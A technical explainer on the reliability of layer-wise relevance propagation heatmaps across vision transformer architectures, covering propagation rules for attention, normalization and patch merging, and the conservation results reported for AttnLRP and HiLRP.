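# How reliable relevance-propagation maps are across vision transformer architectures and model versions

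## Relevance maps, vision transformers and the meanings of reliability

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output. For an image classifier, LRP starts from the score the network gives to one class, such as "koala", and distributes that score backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share. Drawn as colours over the image, the shares form a heatmap. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They tried it on, among other things, networks for handwritten digits and a ready-made network for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Vision transformers arrived five years later. Their designs differ considerably, and their developers keep releasing new versions. Whether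 LRP heatmaps deserve trust on all of these models depends partly on what one means by trust, because a heatmap can be trustworthy in one sense and not in another.

### How a vision transformer reaches a score

The transformer began as a design for machine translation. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built it around attention, an operation that lets each element of a sequence draw information from the others. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied nearly the same design to images by treating each one as a sequence of small squares. Their model is the original vision transformer, or ViT.

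The network first cuts the image into patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 raw numbers (256 pixels in three colours), and a learned linear map turns them into a vector called a token. The network adds to each token a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the image. It also puts a class token, which corresponds to no patch, at the front of the sequence. The class token starts out the same for every image and gathers information as it passes through the network.

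In ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches, the resulting 197 tokens pass through twelve layers. Each layer has an attention block, followed by a small two-layer network that processes every token separately. The attention block computes three vectors from each token by linear maps: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the block compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the block's output for the token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In symbols,

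Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. ViT-B/16 does this twelve times in parallel within each layer, with different learned maps each time, and then combines the results.

LayerNorm and residual connections are smaller parts of the architecture, but they cause disproportionate trouble for LRP. LayerNorm, which comes before each block, subtracts the mean of a token's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. A residual connection adds each block's input to its output, so information can also bypass the block. After the last layer, a linear map turns the class token into one logit per class. The logits are raw scores that a softmax would convert into probabilities. LRP usually divides up the logit of a single class.

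### Attribution maps and the rival ways of making them

An attribution map gives each pixel or patch a score for its contribution to one prediction. Each map is specific to one image, one class and one trained network, called the backbone. In LRP, as Bach and colleagues defined it, positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it.

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, warn that a heatmap is not a complete explanation of a network. A visually sharp map can be unfaithful to the model, and a faithful one can show that the model relies on an unwanted shortcut. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that researchers now use attributions to find and correct spurious behaviour in vision models, so errors in the maps can lead to faulty corrections.

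LRP has four main groups of competitors.

- Gradient methods measure how strongly the class score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
- Class activation mapping, in its common form Grad-CAM, takes a grid of features from late in the network and adds them up into a coarse map, weighting each feature by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it.
- Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together, with an allowance for the residual connections, and reads off how much of each patch reaches the class token.
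- Perturbation methods cover or alter parts of the image and record what happens to the output.

Each group of methods depends on some property of the network. Rollout needs explicit attention weights and a class token, and Grad-CAM needs a usable spatial grid. Perturbation methods need only the output, so they are the most portable, but they must run the network many times.

### The basic LRP rule

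Take a layer in which neuron i computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Input j has activation a_j, and the weight from j to i is w_ij. Suppose that each neuron i already holds some relevance R_i, passed down from the layers above. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues then gives input j the relevance

R_j = Σ_i ( a_j w_ij / Σ_j′ a_j′ w_ij′ ) R_i

Relevance propagation starts at the output, where the relevance equals the logit, and works back layer by layer to the pixels. At each layer, it divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to the neuron's sum. An input's relevance is the total of the shares it receives from every neuron it feeds.

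For example, if a neuron has two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and weights 1.5 and 1, their contributions are 3 and 1, which sum to 4. If the neuron holds relevance 8, the first input receives 3/4 of it, which is 6, and the second receives 1/4, which is 2. These shares add up to 8. The same holds for every neuron in a larger layer, because each neuron's fractions sum to 1. The relevance in each layer therefore sums to the score being explained, a property called conservation.

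If the second weight is changed to −1, the contributions become 3 and −1, their sum is 2, and the shares are 12 and −4. The shares still total 8, although the first is larger than the total. With a second weight of −2.99, the sum shrinks to 0.01 and the shares become 2,400 and −2,392. They still total 8, but their size now reflects the near-cancellation in the denominator more than anything about the image.

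Bach and colleagues keep the shares bounded by adding a small constant ε, the stabilizer, to the denominator when the sum is positive and subtracting it when the sum is negative. In the last example, an ε of 0.01 would double the denominator and reduce the shares to 1,200 and −1,196. These total 4, so the stabilizer has absorbed half of the relevance. Practical values are far smaller. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), an extension of LRP to newer vision transformers, sets ε to one millionth. A bias, a constant that a neuron adds to its sum, can absorb relevance in the same way.

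Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy, so two LRP maps of the same prediction may legitimately differ. The basic rule covers only layers that compute weighted sums with fixed weights. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, and LayerNorm divides each token by a statistic computed from that token, so a transformer needs further rules for both.

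### Designs that go by the name of vision transformer

In the original ViT, every patch attends to every other, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the number of patches. This is manageable with 196 patches, but patches of 4 by 4 pixels would turn the same image into 3,136 tokens, with nearly ten million pairs to compare in each attention operation. Much of the variety among later vision transformers comes from attempts to avoid this computation, often by bringing back features of convolutional networks, the older type of image model that slides small filters across the picture.

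- Isotropic designs, such as ViT-B/16 and DeiT, keep a single grid of patches throughout and let every patch attend to every other; DeiT mainly changes the training, so that ImageNet alone suffices.
- Windowed attention is the device of Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, who confine attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches, shift the windows between successive layers, and merge neighbouring patches two by two between stages.
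- Spatial-reduction attention belongs to PVT, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Pyramid Vision Transformer*, built as a pyramid of shrinking grids; each patch still attends across the whole image, but to a coarsened set of keys and values.
- Multi-axis attention, found in MaxViT, combines attention inside local blocks with attention over a sparse grid spanning the image, and *A survey of the Vision Transformers and their CNN-Transformer based Variants* (2023) notes that each of its building blocks also contains a convolution.
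- Linear attention, found in EfficientViT, does without the softmax and multiplies keys with values first, so the network never forms a table of patch-to-patch weights.
- Convolutional hybrids, such as MobileViT, interleave convolutional stages with transformer stages.

Swin, PVT and several of the others are hierarchical, meaning they lower their resolution in stages. For a 224-pixel image, Swin starts with a 56 by 56 grid of tokens and ends with a 7 by 7 grid. A relevance method has to carry shares of relevance back through each of these reductions, which the original ViT does not have.

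### What changes from one version to the next

Two models can share a design but have different trained weights. A saved set of trained weights is called a checkpoint, and checkpoints can differ in several ways.

The smallest change is the random seed, which determines settings such as the starting weights and the order of the training images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of their models three times. For ViT-L/16, pretrained on Google's in-house JFT collection of 303 million images, accuracy on ImageNet averaged 87.76%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. Such similar accuracy does not show whether the three networks relied on the same pixels.

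Training data makes a more visible difference. The same ViT-L/16 design reached 85.30% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a public set of 14 million images. The pretraining objective can change too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 to predict hidden patches instead of labels. After fine-tuning, it reached 79.9% on ImageNet, 2 points above training from scratch and 4 points below pretraining with labels.

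Fine-tuning trains a network further to adapt it to a particular task. It replaces the final linear map with a new one and adjusts the rest of the weights. It often raises the image resolution too. At 384 pixels, ViT-B/16 divides the image into 576 patches instead of the previous 196, so the grid of a patch-level map also changes.

Finally, developers release revised versions of an architecture under the same name. Recent evaluations of attribution methods use PVT v2 and MobileViT v2, for example. A propagation rule written for an operation in the first version may not fit its replacement in the second.

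### Four questions about reliability

Calling LRP "reliable" on vision transformers could mean any of four things: that the method runs on the model, that its numbers have the meaning the method assigns to them, that the map stays the same when nothing relevant changes, or that conclusions about the method carry over to another model or test.

Deciding whether a method runs on a model involves some judgement. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight backbones, but reported AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for softmax attention, only on ViT-B/16. It left the entries for the other six transformers blank because the released software has no specific rules for their attention and can only fall back on a generic treatment. The HiLRP paper, by an overlapping group of authors, did the opposite and printed scores for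 such a fallback on Swin, PVT and others. Both choices are defensible, but getting a heatmap from a program is weak evidence that the method applies.

LRP is meant to give its values a more specific meaning than rival methods do. Nishankar and colleagues require an attribution to decompose the prediction, so that the values are parts of the logit and add up to it. The values in a plain gradient map are sensitivities, and their sum has no particular interpretation. One can check whether an LRP map meets the requirement by adding up its values and comparing the total with the logit. Visual inspection is not enough, since a map with the wrong total can still highlight the animal in the image.

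A stable map changes little when the image changes in ways that should not matter, such as the addition of faint noise. The 13-method benchmark measured stability with Max-Sensitivity, which records how much a map changes when the input is altered slightly, so lower scores mean steadier maps. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout scored 0.090, AttnLRP 0.926 and a simple gradient method (input times gradient) 3.291. A map that ignored the image altogether would score zero, the best possible result, so a low score alone does not show that a map is reliable.

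Maps are also difficult to compare between checkpoints. If two training runs produce different maps for the same photograph, the method may be erratic, or the two networks may have learned to use different evidence, in which case good maps should differ.

A method's ranking on one backbone is a poor guide to its ranking on another, at least for gradient, class-activation and perturbation methods. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each backbone by the pointing game, which tests whether the highest point of a map lands on the labelled object, and then correlated the rankings between backbones. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. The average was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48, and the correlation fell to 0.17 between a convolutional network and the larger of two EfficientViT models. The comparison doesn't include LRP because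 the benchmark has AttnLRP scores for only one backbone.

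## How relevance is passed back through a transformer

The basic rule needs a fixed weight for every input, which attention and LayerNorm do not provide. The obvious stand-in for a missing weight is a derivative. Close to a given input, a smooth function behaves almost like a weighted sum whose weights are its slopes, an approximation known as a first-order Taylor expansion. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, build their rules for transformers on it. For an operation f_i with inputs a_j they write

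f_i(a) = Σ_j (∂f_i/∂a_j) a_j + b_i

where b_i is whatever the slopes leave over. Input j then receives

R_j = Σ_i ( (∂f_i/∂a_j) a_j / f_i(a) ) R_i

with the usual stabilizer in the denominator. When f_i is a weighted sum, the derivative is the weight w_ij, and this is the basic rule again.

If a program applies the formula at every step, the divisions cancel between layers, and the final map is the same as the one from input times gradient, a simple method that multiplies the gradient of the logit by the input. Designing LRP for a transformer therefore means deciding where to depart from the plain gradient.

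Whether relevance survives a step depends on the remainder b_i, and there is a quick way to check. Multiply all the inputs by a factor t and see what happens to the output. If the output grows by t to the power k, a theorem of Euler's gives

Σ_j (∂f/∂a_j) a_j = k f

If multiplying an operation's inputs by t multiplies its output by t^k, the inputs' shares add up to k times the output. They add up to the output for a weighted sum (k = 1), to zero for normalization (k = 0), and to twice the output for a product of two activations (k = 2). The softmax doesn't scale as a power of t, so the total of its shares varies with the input.

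### Normalization

Doubling every entry of a token also doubles its standard deviation, so the division in LayerNorm gives the same result. A simplified example shows how this affects relevance. If normalization divides a = (3, 4) by its length, 5, then y₁ = 3/5 = 0.6. The derivative of y₁ with respect to a₁ is 1/5 − 9/125 = 0.128, and multiplying by 3 gives a relevance share of +0.384. The derivative with respect to a₂ is −12/125 = −0.096, and multiplying by 4 gives −0.384, so the shares sum to zero even though the output is 0.6.

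In practice, LayerNorm adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, but this preserves almost none of the relevance. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived the fraction of relevance that is lost. Achtibat and colleagues report it as the variance divided by the sum of the variance and the constant. With a variance of 1 and a constant of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through. Residual connections carry some relevance around the LayerNorms inside the layers, but ViT applies a last LayerNorm just before the final linear map, and no residual connection bypasses it. The whole map therefore sums to almost zero, even though individual pixels may have large positive or negative values.

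Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the denominator as a constant. In the example, |a| is fixed at 5, so y₁ is a₁ divided by 5, and the full 0.6 goes to a₁. Each entry keeps its relevance through the division, which gives the identity rule its name. Achtibat and colleagues later derived the same rule from a Taylor expansion taken at zero instead of at the actual input. The basic rule covers LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned scaling, since both are weighted sums. The learned shift absorbs some relevance, as any bias does.

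The identity rule loses real information. If a₂ grew, y₁ would shrink, and the share of −0.384 reflected that. The rule treats the token's scale as fixed, so it shows how the 0.6 is made up but not what set the scale.

It is also easy to skip the corrected rule by accident. Nishankar and colleagues found that timm, the software library that supplied their models, has its own variants of two normalization layers, and that the corrected rule did not run on them. The program raised no error, but the relevance of each token in the deep layers summed to zero. They added a check that flags any normalization layer running without an LRP rule.

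### Products of two activations

Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and in each product both factors depend on the image. For example, if u = 0.5 and v = 4, their product is 2. The derivative of the product with respect to u is 4, so u gets a share of 0.5 × 4 = 2. By the same calculation, v also gets 2, so the shares add up to 4, twice the product.

One remedy is to halve everything. Achtibat and colleagues reach this rule from the Taylor expansion and again from Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player receives their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. If an absent factor counts as zero, a product stays at zero until its last factor arrives. Every factor is equally likely to be last, so each of N factors receives 1/N of the relevance. (*Playing the Network Backward*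 gives a game-theoretic account of backward rules more generally.)

The output of attention is O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip, where j is the token being updated, i is a token it draws on, and p is an entry of the value vector. The halving rule divides the relevance among the terms of this sum in proportion to their size, and then splits each term equally between its two factors:

R(A_ji) = Σ_p ( A_ji V_ip / 2O_jp ) R_jp

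R(V_ip) = Σ_j ( A_ji V_ip / 2O_jp ) R_jp

The other remedy is to hold one factor fixed. If the attention weights count as constants, the output is an ordinary weighted sum of the values, and the basic rule applies without the 2:

R(V_ip) = Σ_j ( A_ji V_ip / O_jp ) R_jp

Suppose a token puts a weight of 0.75 on a patch with value 2 and a weight of 0.25 on a patch with value 6. The output is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. If the output has relevance 3, the fixed-weight rule gives 1.5 to each value. The halving rule gives 0.75 to each value and 0.75 to each attention weight. Half of the relevance is then on the weights and must be passed back through the softmax, so choosing between the two remedies mostly means choosing how to handle that half.

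### The softmax

The softmax turns scores x_i into weights s_i. Raising one score raises its own weight and takes weight away from all the others. The derivative of s_j with respect to x_i is s_j(1 − s_j) when i and j are the same and −s_j s_i when they differ. Putting these into the Taylor formula and adding up gives Achtibat and colleagues' rule for the softmax:

R(x_i) = x_i ( R(s_i) − s_i Σ_j R(s_j) )

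The weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in the example could come from scores of 1.10 and 0. Each weight holds 0.75 units of relevance, for a total of 1.5. The first score receives 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 1.5), or about −0.41, and the second receives nothing because it is zero. The negative sign makes sense because the first score directs attention to the patch with the smaller value, which lowers the output. But the softmax received 1.5 units and passed back only −0.41, so the other 1.91 went into the remainder, b. The values and scores together keep about 1.09 of the attention output's 3 units.

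Achtibat and colleagues defend the remainder, the relevance that the softmax rule does not pass on. When all the scores are zero, the softmax still returns 1/N for each of N tokens, about 0.005 for the 197 tokens of ViT-B/16, so part of its output does not depend on the scores. They compare this part to a neuron's bias. Bach and colleagues had treated biases as extra neurons with their own relevance, and if the remainder is counted that way, no relevance is lost. Nishankar and colleagues count only what the rule passes on, so they class it as non-conserving. The disagreement is more about what to count than about the arithmetic, but it affects how to read any claim that AttnLRP conserves relevance.

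Forcing the missing relevance back onto the scores works badly. Some earlier methods did this with the identity rule at the softmax, and others spread the remainder evenly over the scores. Under the identity rule, the second score in the example would receive a relevance of 0.75 although its value is 0. The next step back divides that relevance by the score plus the stabilizer, which gives 750,000 if the stabilizer is one millionth. In a language model, Achtibat and colleagues saw relevance values as large as 10¹⁵ with either method, and the maps looked like random noise. Under the Taylor rule or constant weights, the values ranged from −4 to 4. Another option is to leave the remainder out of the denominator, but this can flip the signs of the shares.

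Treating the attention weights as constants avoids all of this because no relevance enters the softmax, but it also means that queries and keys receive none. A patch that matters only because it steers attention towards other patches therefore gets no relevance for doing so. The Taylor rule can also miss such a patch when attention settles almost entirely on one token. The slopes of the softmax are then nearly zero, so the half of the relevance that went to the attention weights ends up in the remainder, while the other half continues through the values.

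### From Chefer's method to AttnLRP

The main methods combine these repairs differently. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) proposed an early method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Ali and colleagues developed conservative propagation (CP-LRP), and Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) introduced PA-LRP, which adds relevance for position. HiLRP takes most of its treatment of attention from CP-LRP.

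| Method | Division in LayerNorm | Attention weights times values | Softmax | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | Identity rule | Basic rule on both factors, then rescaling | Identity rule | Relevance of attention weights combined with gradients |
| CP-LRP | Identity rule | Values only | Constant | Relevance at the input |
| AttnLRP | Identity rule | Split equally | Taylor rule | Relevance at the input |
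| PA-LRP | Identity rule | Split equally | Taylor rule | Positive relevance of patches and positions |
| HiLRP | Identity rule | Values only | Constant | Relevance at the input |

Chefer, Gur and Wolf do not read their map off at the pixels. They propagate relevance back to the attention weights of each layer, multiply it by the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights, set negative results to zero, and average over the parallel attention operations. In symbols, each layer contributes

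Ā = I + mean( (∇A ⊙ R_A)⁺ )

where ∇A holds the gradients, R_A the relevances, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and I, the identity matrix, stands for the residual connection. They multiply these matrices together across layers, as in attention rollout, and take the row that belongs to the class token. This makes the map specific to a class, which plain rollout is not. It also means that the values no longer divide up the logit, that the map cannot show evidence against the class, and that its resolution is one number per patch. Achtibat and colleagues, whose own method competes with it, describe the result as closer to an average of squared relevance than to relevance as Bach and colleagues defined it. They add that a follow-up by Chefer and colleagues dropped the relevance altogether, kept only attention times gradient, and found that the maps became more faithful. A map from "Chefer's method"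 may therefore contain no LRP at all, depending on which of the two papers it follows.

CP-LRP returned to relevance in the original sense. It needs only two changes to a standard gradient computation. It treats the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators as constants, and it multiplies the gradient by the input. The remaining operations are weighted sums or functions with one input and one output, such as the nonlinearity in each block's two-layer network, where the relevance can only go to that one input. Ali and colleagues developed the method for language models, and its maps are noisy on vision transformers.

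AttnLRP uses the Taylor rule to assign relevance to queries and keys. One argument for this is that attention determines which patches a transformer combines, so a map that leaves this out is incomplete. The other is that relevance passed through the queries and keys can show which neurons in those parts mattered. For ordinary vision transformers, though, Achtibat and colleagues prefer a treatment of the softmax that is slower than the rule above. They advise anyone who needs speed to hold the attention weights constant instead, as CP-LRP does, because the difference in their perturbation tests was minimal. Changing the rule for linear layers made far more difference.

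### The gamma rule

Gradients in deep networks tend to vary erratically from one input to the next, and Achtibat and colleagues found the resulting noise much worse in vision transformers than in language models. They suspect that the discrete nature of text may have something to do with it. The noise enters LRP through the near-cancellations that the basic rule handles so badly. The gamma rule, which LRP researchers had already used on other networks, dampens them by giving extra weight to contributions that agree with the sign of the neuron's sum. Write z_ij for the contribution a_j w_ij, z_i for the sum of the contributions to neuron i, and z⁺ for a contribution with negative values set to zero. When z_i is positive,

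R_j = Σ_i ( (z_ij + γ z_ij⁺) / (z_i + γ Σ_k z_ik⁺) ) R_i

When z_i is negative, the rule boosts the negative contributions instead. Setting γ to 0 restores the basic rule. As γ grows without limit, only the contributions with the same sign as z_i receive relevance.

In the earlier example of near-cancellation, contributions of 3 and −2.99 turned a relevance of 8 into shares of 2,400 and −2,392. With γ = 0.25, the positive contribution counts as 3.75, the denominator becomes 0.76, and the shares are about 39.5 and −31.5, which still add up to 8. However close the cancellation, the positive shares cannot exceed (1 + γ)/γ times the relevance, which is five times here, whereas with γ = 0 there is no limit.

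HiLRP uses a slightly different formula, which boosts positive weights instead of positive contributions:

R_j = Σ_i ( a_j (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k (w_ik + γ w_ik⁺) ) R_i

The two agree when all activations are positive, as they often are in older convolutional networks. In a transformer, LayerNorm centres each token near zero, so about half of its outputs are usually negative. A positive weight on a negative activation makes a negative contribution, and HiLRP's formula as printed enlarges it. The limit of five times the relevance then no longer holds, because the boosted terms can also cancel each other.

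In theory, the rule conserves relevance for any γ, so conservation cannot determine which γ to use. A larger value gives a cleaner map but understates the evidence against the class. Achtibat and colleagues list the need to tune γ to the model and dataset as a limitation of AttnLRP. Nishankar and colleagues chose 0.25 for all their models because it gave good localization, but had to lower it to 0.05 in the convolutional layers of EfficientViT. At 0.25 no relevance reached that network's input, and below about 0.03 the near-cancellations returned. They also found that γ changed the relevance totals on EfficientViT, even though the rule should conserve them. An LRP map of a vision transformer therefore depends on an empirically chosen γ, and two papers that both report "AttnLRP" or "CP-LRP" may have used different values.

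### Relevance for position

Because of the position embeddings, an entry z of a token entering the first layer is the sum of a patch part E and a position part P. LRP methods before PA-LRP followed the relevance of E back to the pixels and dropped whatever belonged to P. Bakish and colleagues apply the basic rule to the addition:

R(P) = P / (P + E) × R(z)

If an input entry is the sum of a patch embedding value of 3 and a position embedding value of 1, and it holds relevance 8, the patch gets 6 and its position gets 2. A map that leaves out the position's share cannot add up to the logit, and in three sizes of DeiT the reported share is between 9% and 22% of the total. Position embeddings don't correspond to any pixels, so PA-LRP adds their relevance to the patch at that position.

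Other transformers add position information during attention. Rotary embeddings rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position in the sequence. PA-LRP treats this rotation as another product and assigns the rotation matrix half the relevance of each rotated query and key. It then collects this relevance separately at every layer so that negative values in one layer cannot cancel positive ones in another. Such rules work only if relevance passes through the attention scores, so they cannot be combined with CP-LRP, which sends none there. Swin adds a learned relative-position bias to its attention scores, and any method that holds the attention weights constant gives that bias no relevance.

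Bakish and colleagues construct a two-token model to show that standard rules can fail outright. Its query, key and value weights are all zero, the values are a constant, and only a distance penalty determines how much attention each token receives. Standard LRP returns zero for both tokens, which they call unfaithful because the output does depend on position. One could also defend the zeros, because the tokens' content has no influence on this model's output and most people read a heatmap as a statement about image content. With position relevance added, a heatmap shows which pixels and positions supported a class, rather than which pixels alone did. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a heatmap that combines them does not show how much of a patch's score came from its content.

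PA-LRP's conservation proof also doesn't extend to the final map. The proof covers signed relevance, but the map sums only the positive values, across all of a token's entries and all layers. If one entry holds 12 and another −4, they contribute 12 to the map instead of 8. The map therefore doesn't show how the logit is divided among the tokens, even where every propagation rule conserves relevance.

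### Four types of operation

AttnLRP and CP-LRP provide rules for the operations inside a transformer block on a fixed grid of patches, but not for merging patches between stages. Writing a new rule for every new module would be slow. Nishankar and colleagues observed that the newer designs mostly rearrange familiar operations, so HiLRP sorts every operation into one of four types.

- Linear maps are weighted sums with fixed weights, including the maps that produce queries, keys and values, convolutions, and residual additions. They follow the gamma rule, except that residual additions need no special treatment.
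- Bilinear mixing multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. HiLRP by default holds one of them fixed.
- Normalization and gating multiply or divide an activation by a number computed from the activations themselves, as LayerNorm and the softmax do. HiLRP treats that number as a constant.
- Reindexing moves activations around without combining them, for example when Swin cuts the grid into windows or shifts them. The relevance moves along with the activations.

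A block of ViT-B/16 uses all four types of operation. Linear maps produce the queries, keys and values, and reindexing distributes them among the twelve attention heads. Each head multiplies the queries by the keys (bilinear), normalizes the scores with a softmax, and multiplies the resulting weights by the values (bilinear again). A final linear map combines the results. Swin adds more reindexing before and after attention. PVT coarsens its keys and values with a convolution, which is linear. EfficientViT's linear attention consists of products, which are bilinear, and a division, which is a normalization.

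Patch merging, the step that lacked a rule, turns out to be linear. Swin joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end, normalizes the result, and multiplies it by a learned matrix W. For entry p of the joined vector and output channel o, Nishankar and colleagues state the rule as

R_p = Σ_o ( a_p W_op⁺ / Σ_q a_q W_oq⁺ ) R_o

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights. Undoing the joining then returns each share to the patch it came from. Suppose that four patches have one entry each and contribute 2, 2, −1 and 2 to an output that holds relevance 6. If all the activations are positive, the formula gives the patches 2, 2, 0 and 2. Their software actually uses the gamma rule with γ = 0.25, which would give about 2.3, 2.3, −0.9 and 2.3. The printed formula would erase all evidence against the class at this step, while the deployed rule keeps some of it.

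Other networks shrink the grid with convolutions whose windows overlap, so one token can feed several outputs. The same rule applies, and the token's relevance is the sum of its shares from those outputs.

### Why conservation survives composition

Linear maps conserve relevance because the fractions at each neuron sum to 1. Reindexing conserves it trivially, and the other two types conserve it because they become linear when one factor or the denominator is held constant. If each step passes on as much relevance as it receives, so does any sequence of steps, in any order. This is why Nishankar and colleagues can claim to cover a whole family of architectures with only four rules, and why an operation outside the four types needs one new rule but no changes to the others.

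The proof assumes idealized rules under which every step conserves relevance exactly. In practice, biases and stabilizers absorb a little relevance at each step, and these losses compound. A network that kept 98% of its relevance at each of fifty successive steps would end with about 36%. How closely a real network matches the proof therefore has to be measured.

Nishankar and colleagues derive a second property from the same rules. The rules don't depend on absolute position in the image, so if shifting the image only shifts the network's activations, the relevance map shifts in the same way. Real networks rarely meet this condition. In Swin, the windows stay in place when the image shifts. Nishankar and colleagues treat isotropic ViTs as meeting the condition when the shift is a whole number of patches, but learned position embeddings break it there too, because a patch receives a different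 embedding in its new place. The theorem is still useful as an approximation. When they shifted images by whole windows on a pretrained Swin, HiLRP's maps kept a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the originals, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.

### What the four types leave out

The scheme covers every backbone in their benchmark except MobileViT v2. Its attention block fits the four types, but the network around it uses a normalization that subtracts a mean taken over the entire image. Subtraction is linear, so the basic rule technically applies, but it can produce large relevances of opposite sign. If a location has the value 5.1 and the mean is 5.0, the output is 0.1. A relevance of 1 at that output becomes roughly 51 for the location and −50 for the mean, and the −50 is then spread over every location in the image. LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, but only over the entries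 of a single token, so the opposing shares stay within one patch and cancel when the map adds up that token's entries.

Nishankar and colleagues tried treating the image-wide mean as a constant, by analogy with the denominator of LayerNorm. Localization got worse and conservation did not improve, so they dropped the idea and left MobileViT out of their conservation results. MobileViT also needs rules for its channel gates and for convolutions that handle each channel separately. Nishankar and colleagues expect these to be straightforward, but have not yet found a way to handle the image-wide mean.

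State-space models, such as Vision Mamba, fall outside HiLRP's scope for a different reason. They have no attention, and instead read the patches in sequence and update a running state at each one, with coefficients that depend on the current patch. Information from an early patch therefore reaches a late one through a long chain of updates. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari et al., 2024) had already proposed LRP rules for these models, but HiLRP does not yet include any.

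## What conservation shows and what it leaves open

Nishankar and colleagues tested how closely real networks match HiLRP's conservation proof. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they added up the relevance that reached the input and divided it by the logit. A result of 1 means the map accounts for the logit exactly. They compared HiLRP with AttnLRP as someone might run it on a hierarchical model, keeping its transformer rules unchanged and using the plain gradient wherever it has no rule.

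| Backbone | AttnLRP without new rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Most of the AttnLRP maps still peaked on the labelled object, because a map has a highest point even when its values cancel out. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that localization tests cannot detect a wrong total, which seems right. They also conclude that HiLRP's maps are valid where AttnLRP's are not, which is harder to accept because on EfficientViT-B1 HiLRP's total differs from the logit by 87% and AttnLRP's by 100%. They left out MobileViT v2, where HiLRP's total was unstable and negative.

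### Where the zeros come from

Nishankar and colleagues trace the four zeros to timm's normalization layers, where the identity rule did not run. They ran AttnLRP with the same preprocessing as HiLRP but without their own additions, which include the fix for those layers.

The zeros are therefore evidence about a software release more than about AttnLRP's theory. The operations that had no rule, such as patch merging, are linear, and the plain gradient carries relevance through linear layers with no loss except to biases. Anyone who uses the software as released still gets a bad map. The comparison does not include a run of AttnLRP with only the normalization fix, which would show how much HiLRP's other rules contribute. An unpatched normalization removes relevance, so it cannot explain the total of 3.08 on Swin-B, and Nishankar and colleagues do not identify another cause.

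Implementations of LRP have not always fully followed the theory. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations for transformers applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the small networks that follow them.

### Exact at the tokens, approximate at the pixels

HiLRP conserves relevance well inside the network. In a reference implementation with high-precision arithmetic, the patch-merging rule was accurate to about 3 parts in 10¹⁶. On a pretrained Swin-B, total relevance stayed close to the logit at every resolution stage and fell short only at the last step, from the first grid of tokens to the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues therefore claim exact conservation for tokens and approximate conservation for pixels. They attribute the gap to the gamma rule in the convolutions that first process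 the image.

That explanation is incomplete, because the gamma rule itself loses relevance only to biases and the stabilizer. If the software follows the formula, most of the missing relevance is probably on the biases. Preprocessing makes this more likely because it shifts the colours so that a pixel of average colour has the value 0, and an input of 0 cannot receive any relevance. If a patch of average colour raises the class score, the relevance goes to the bias instead.

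*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2025) shows that biases can account for an entire shortfall. Much like CP-LRP, its method treats attention weights, LayerNorm denominators and the gates in activation functions as constants. It then adds the relevance of every bias to that of the input. On seven isotropic vision transformers, this total matched the logit to within rounding. With the same biases but uncorrected gradients, the total differed from the logit by 11.0 on average. Counting the biases separates the relevance that belongs to them from relevance that a faulty rule has created or destroyed. HiLRP's pixel totals leave the biases out, so they cannot distinguish the two.

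When the pixels' relevance adds up to only 13% of the logit, the map may be accurate or misleading. Suppose the logit is 10 and the pixels' relevance totals 1.3. The other 8.7 may belong to the biases, in which case the map correctly shows the pixels' part. Or every pixel may have lost 87% of its share, which would leave the pattern intact. But if the loss fell mainly on certain regions, the map would be misleading, and the total would still be 1.3. Nishankar and colleagues count a total as valid when it is bounded and not zero, which is a much weaker condition than the equation they start from.

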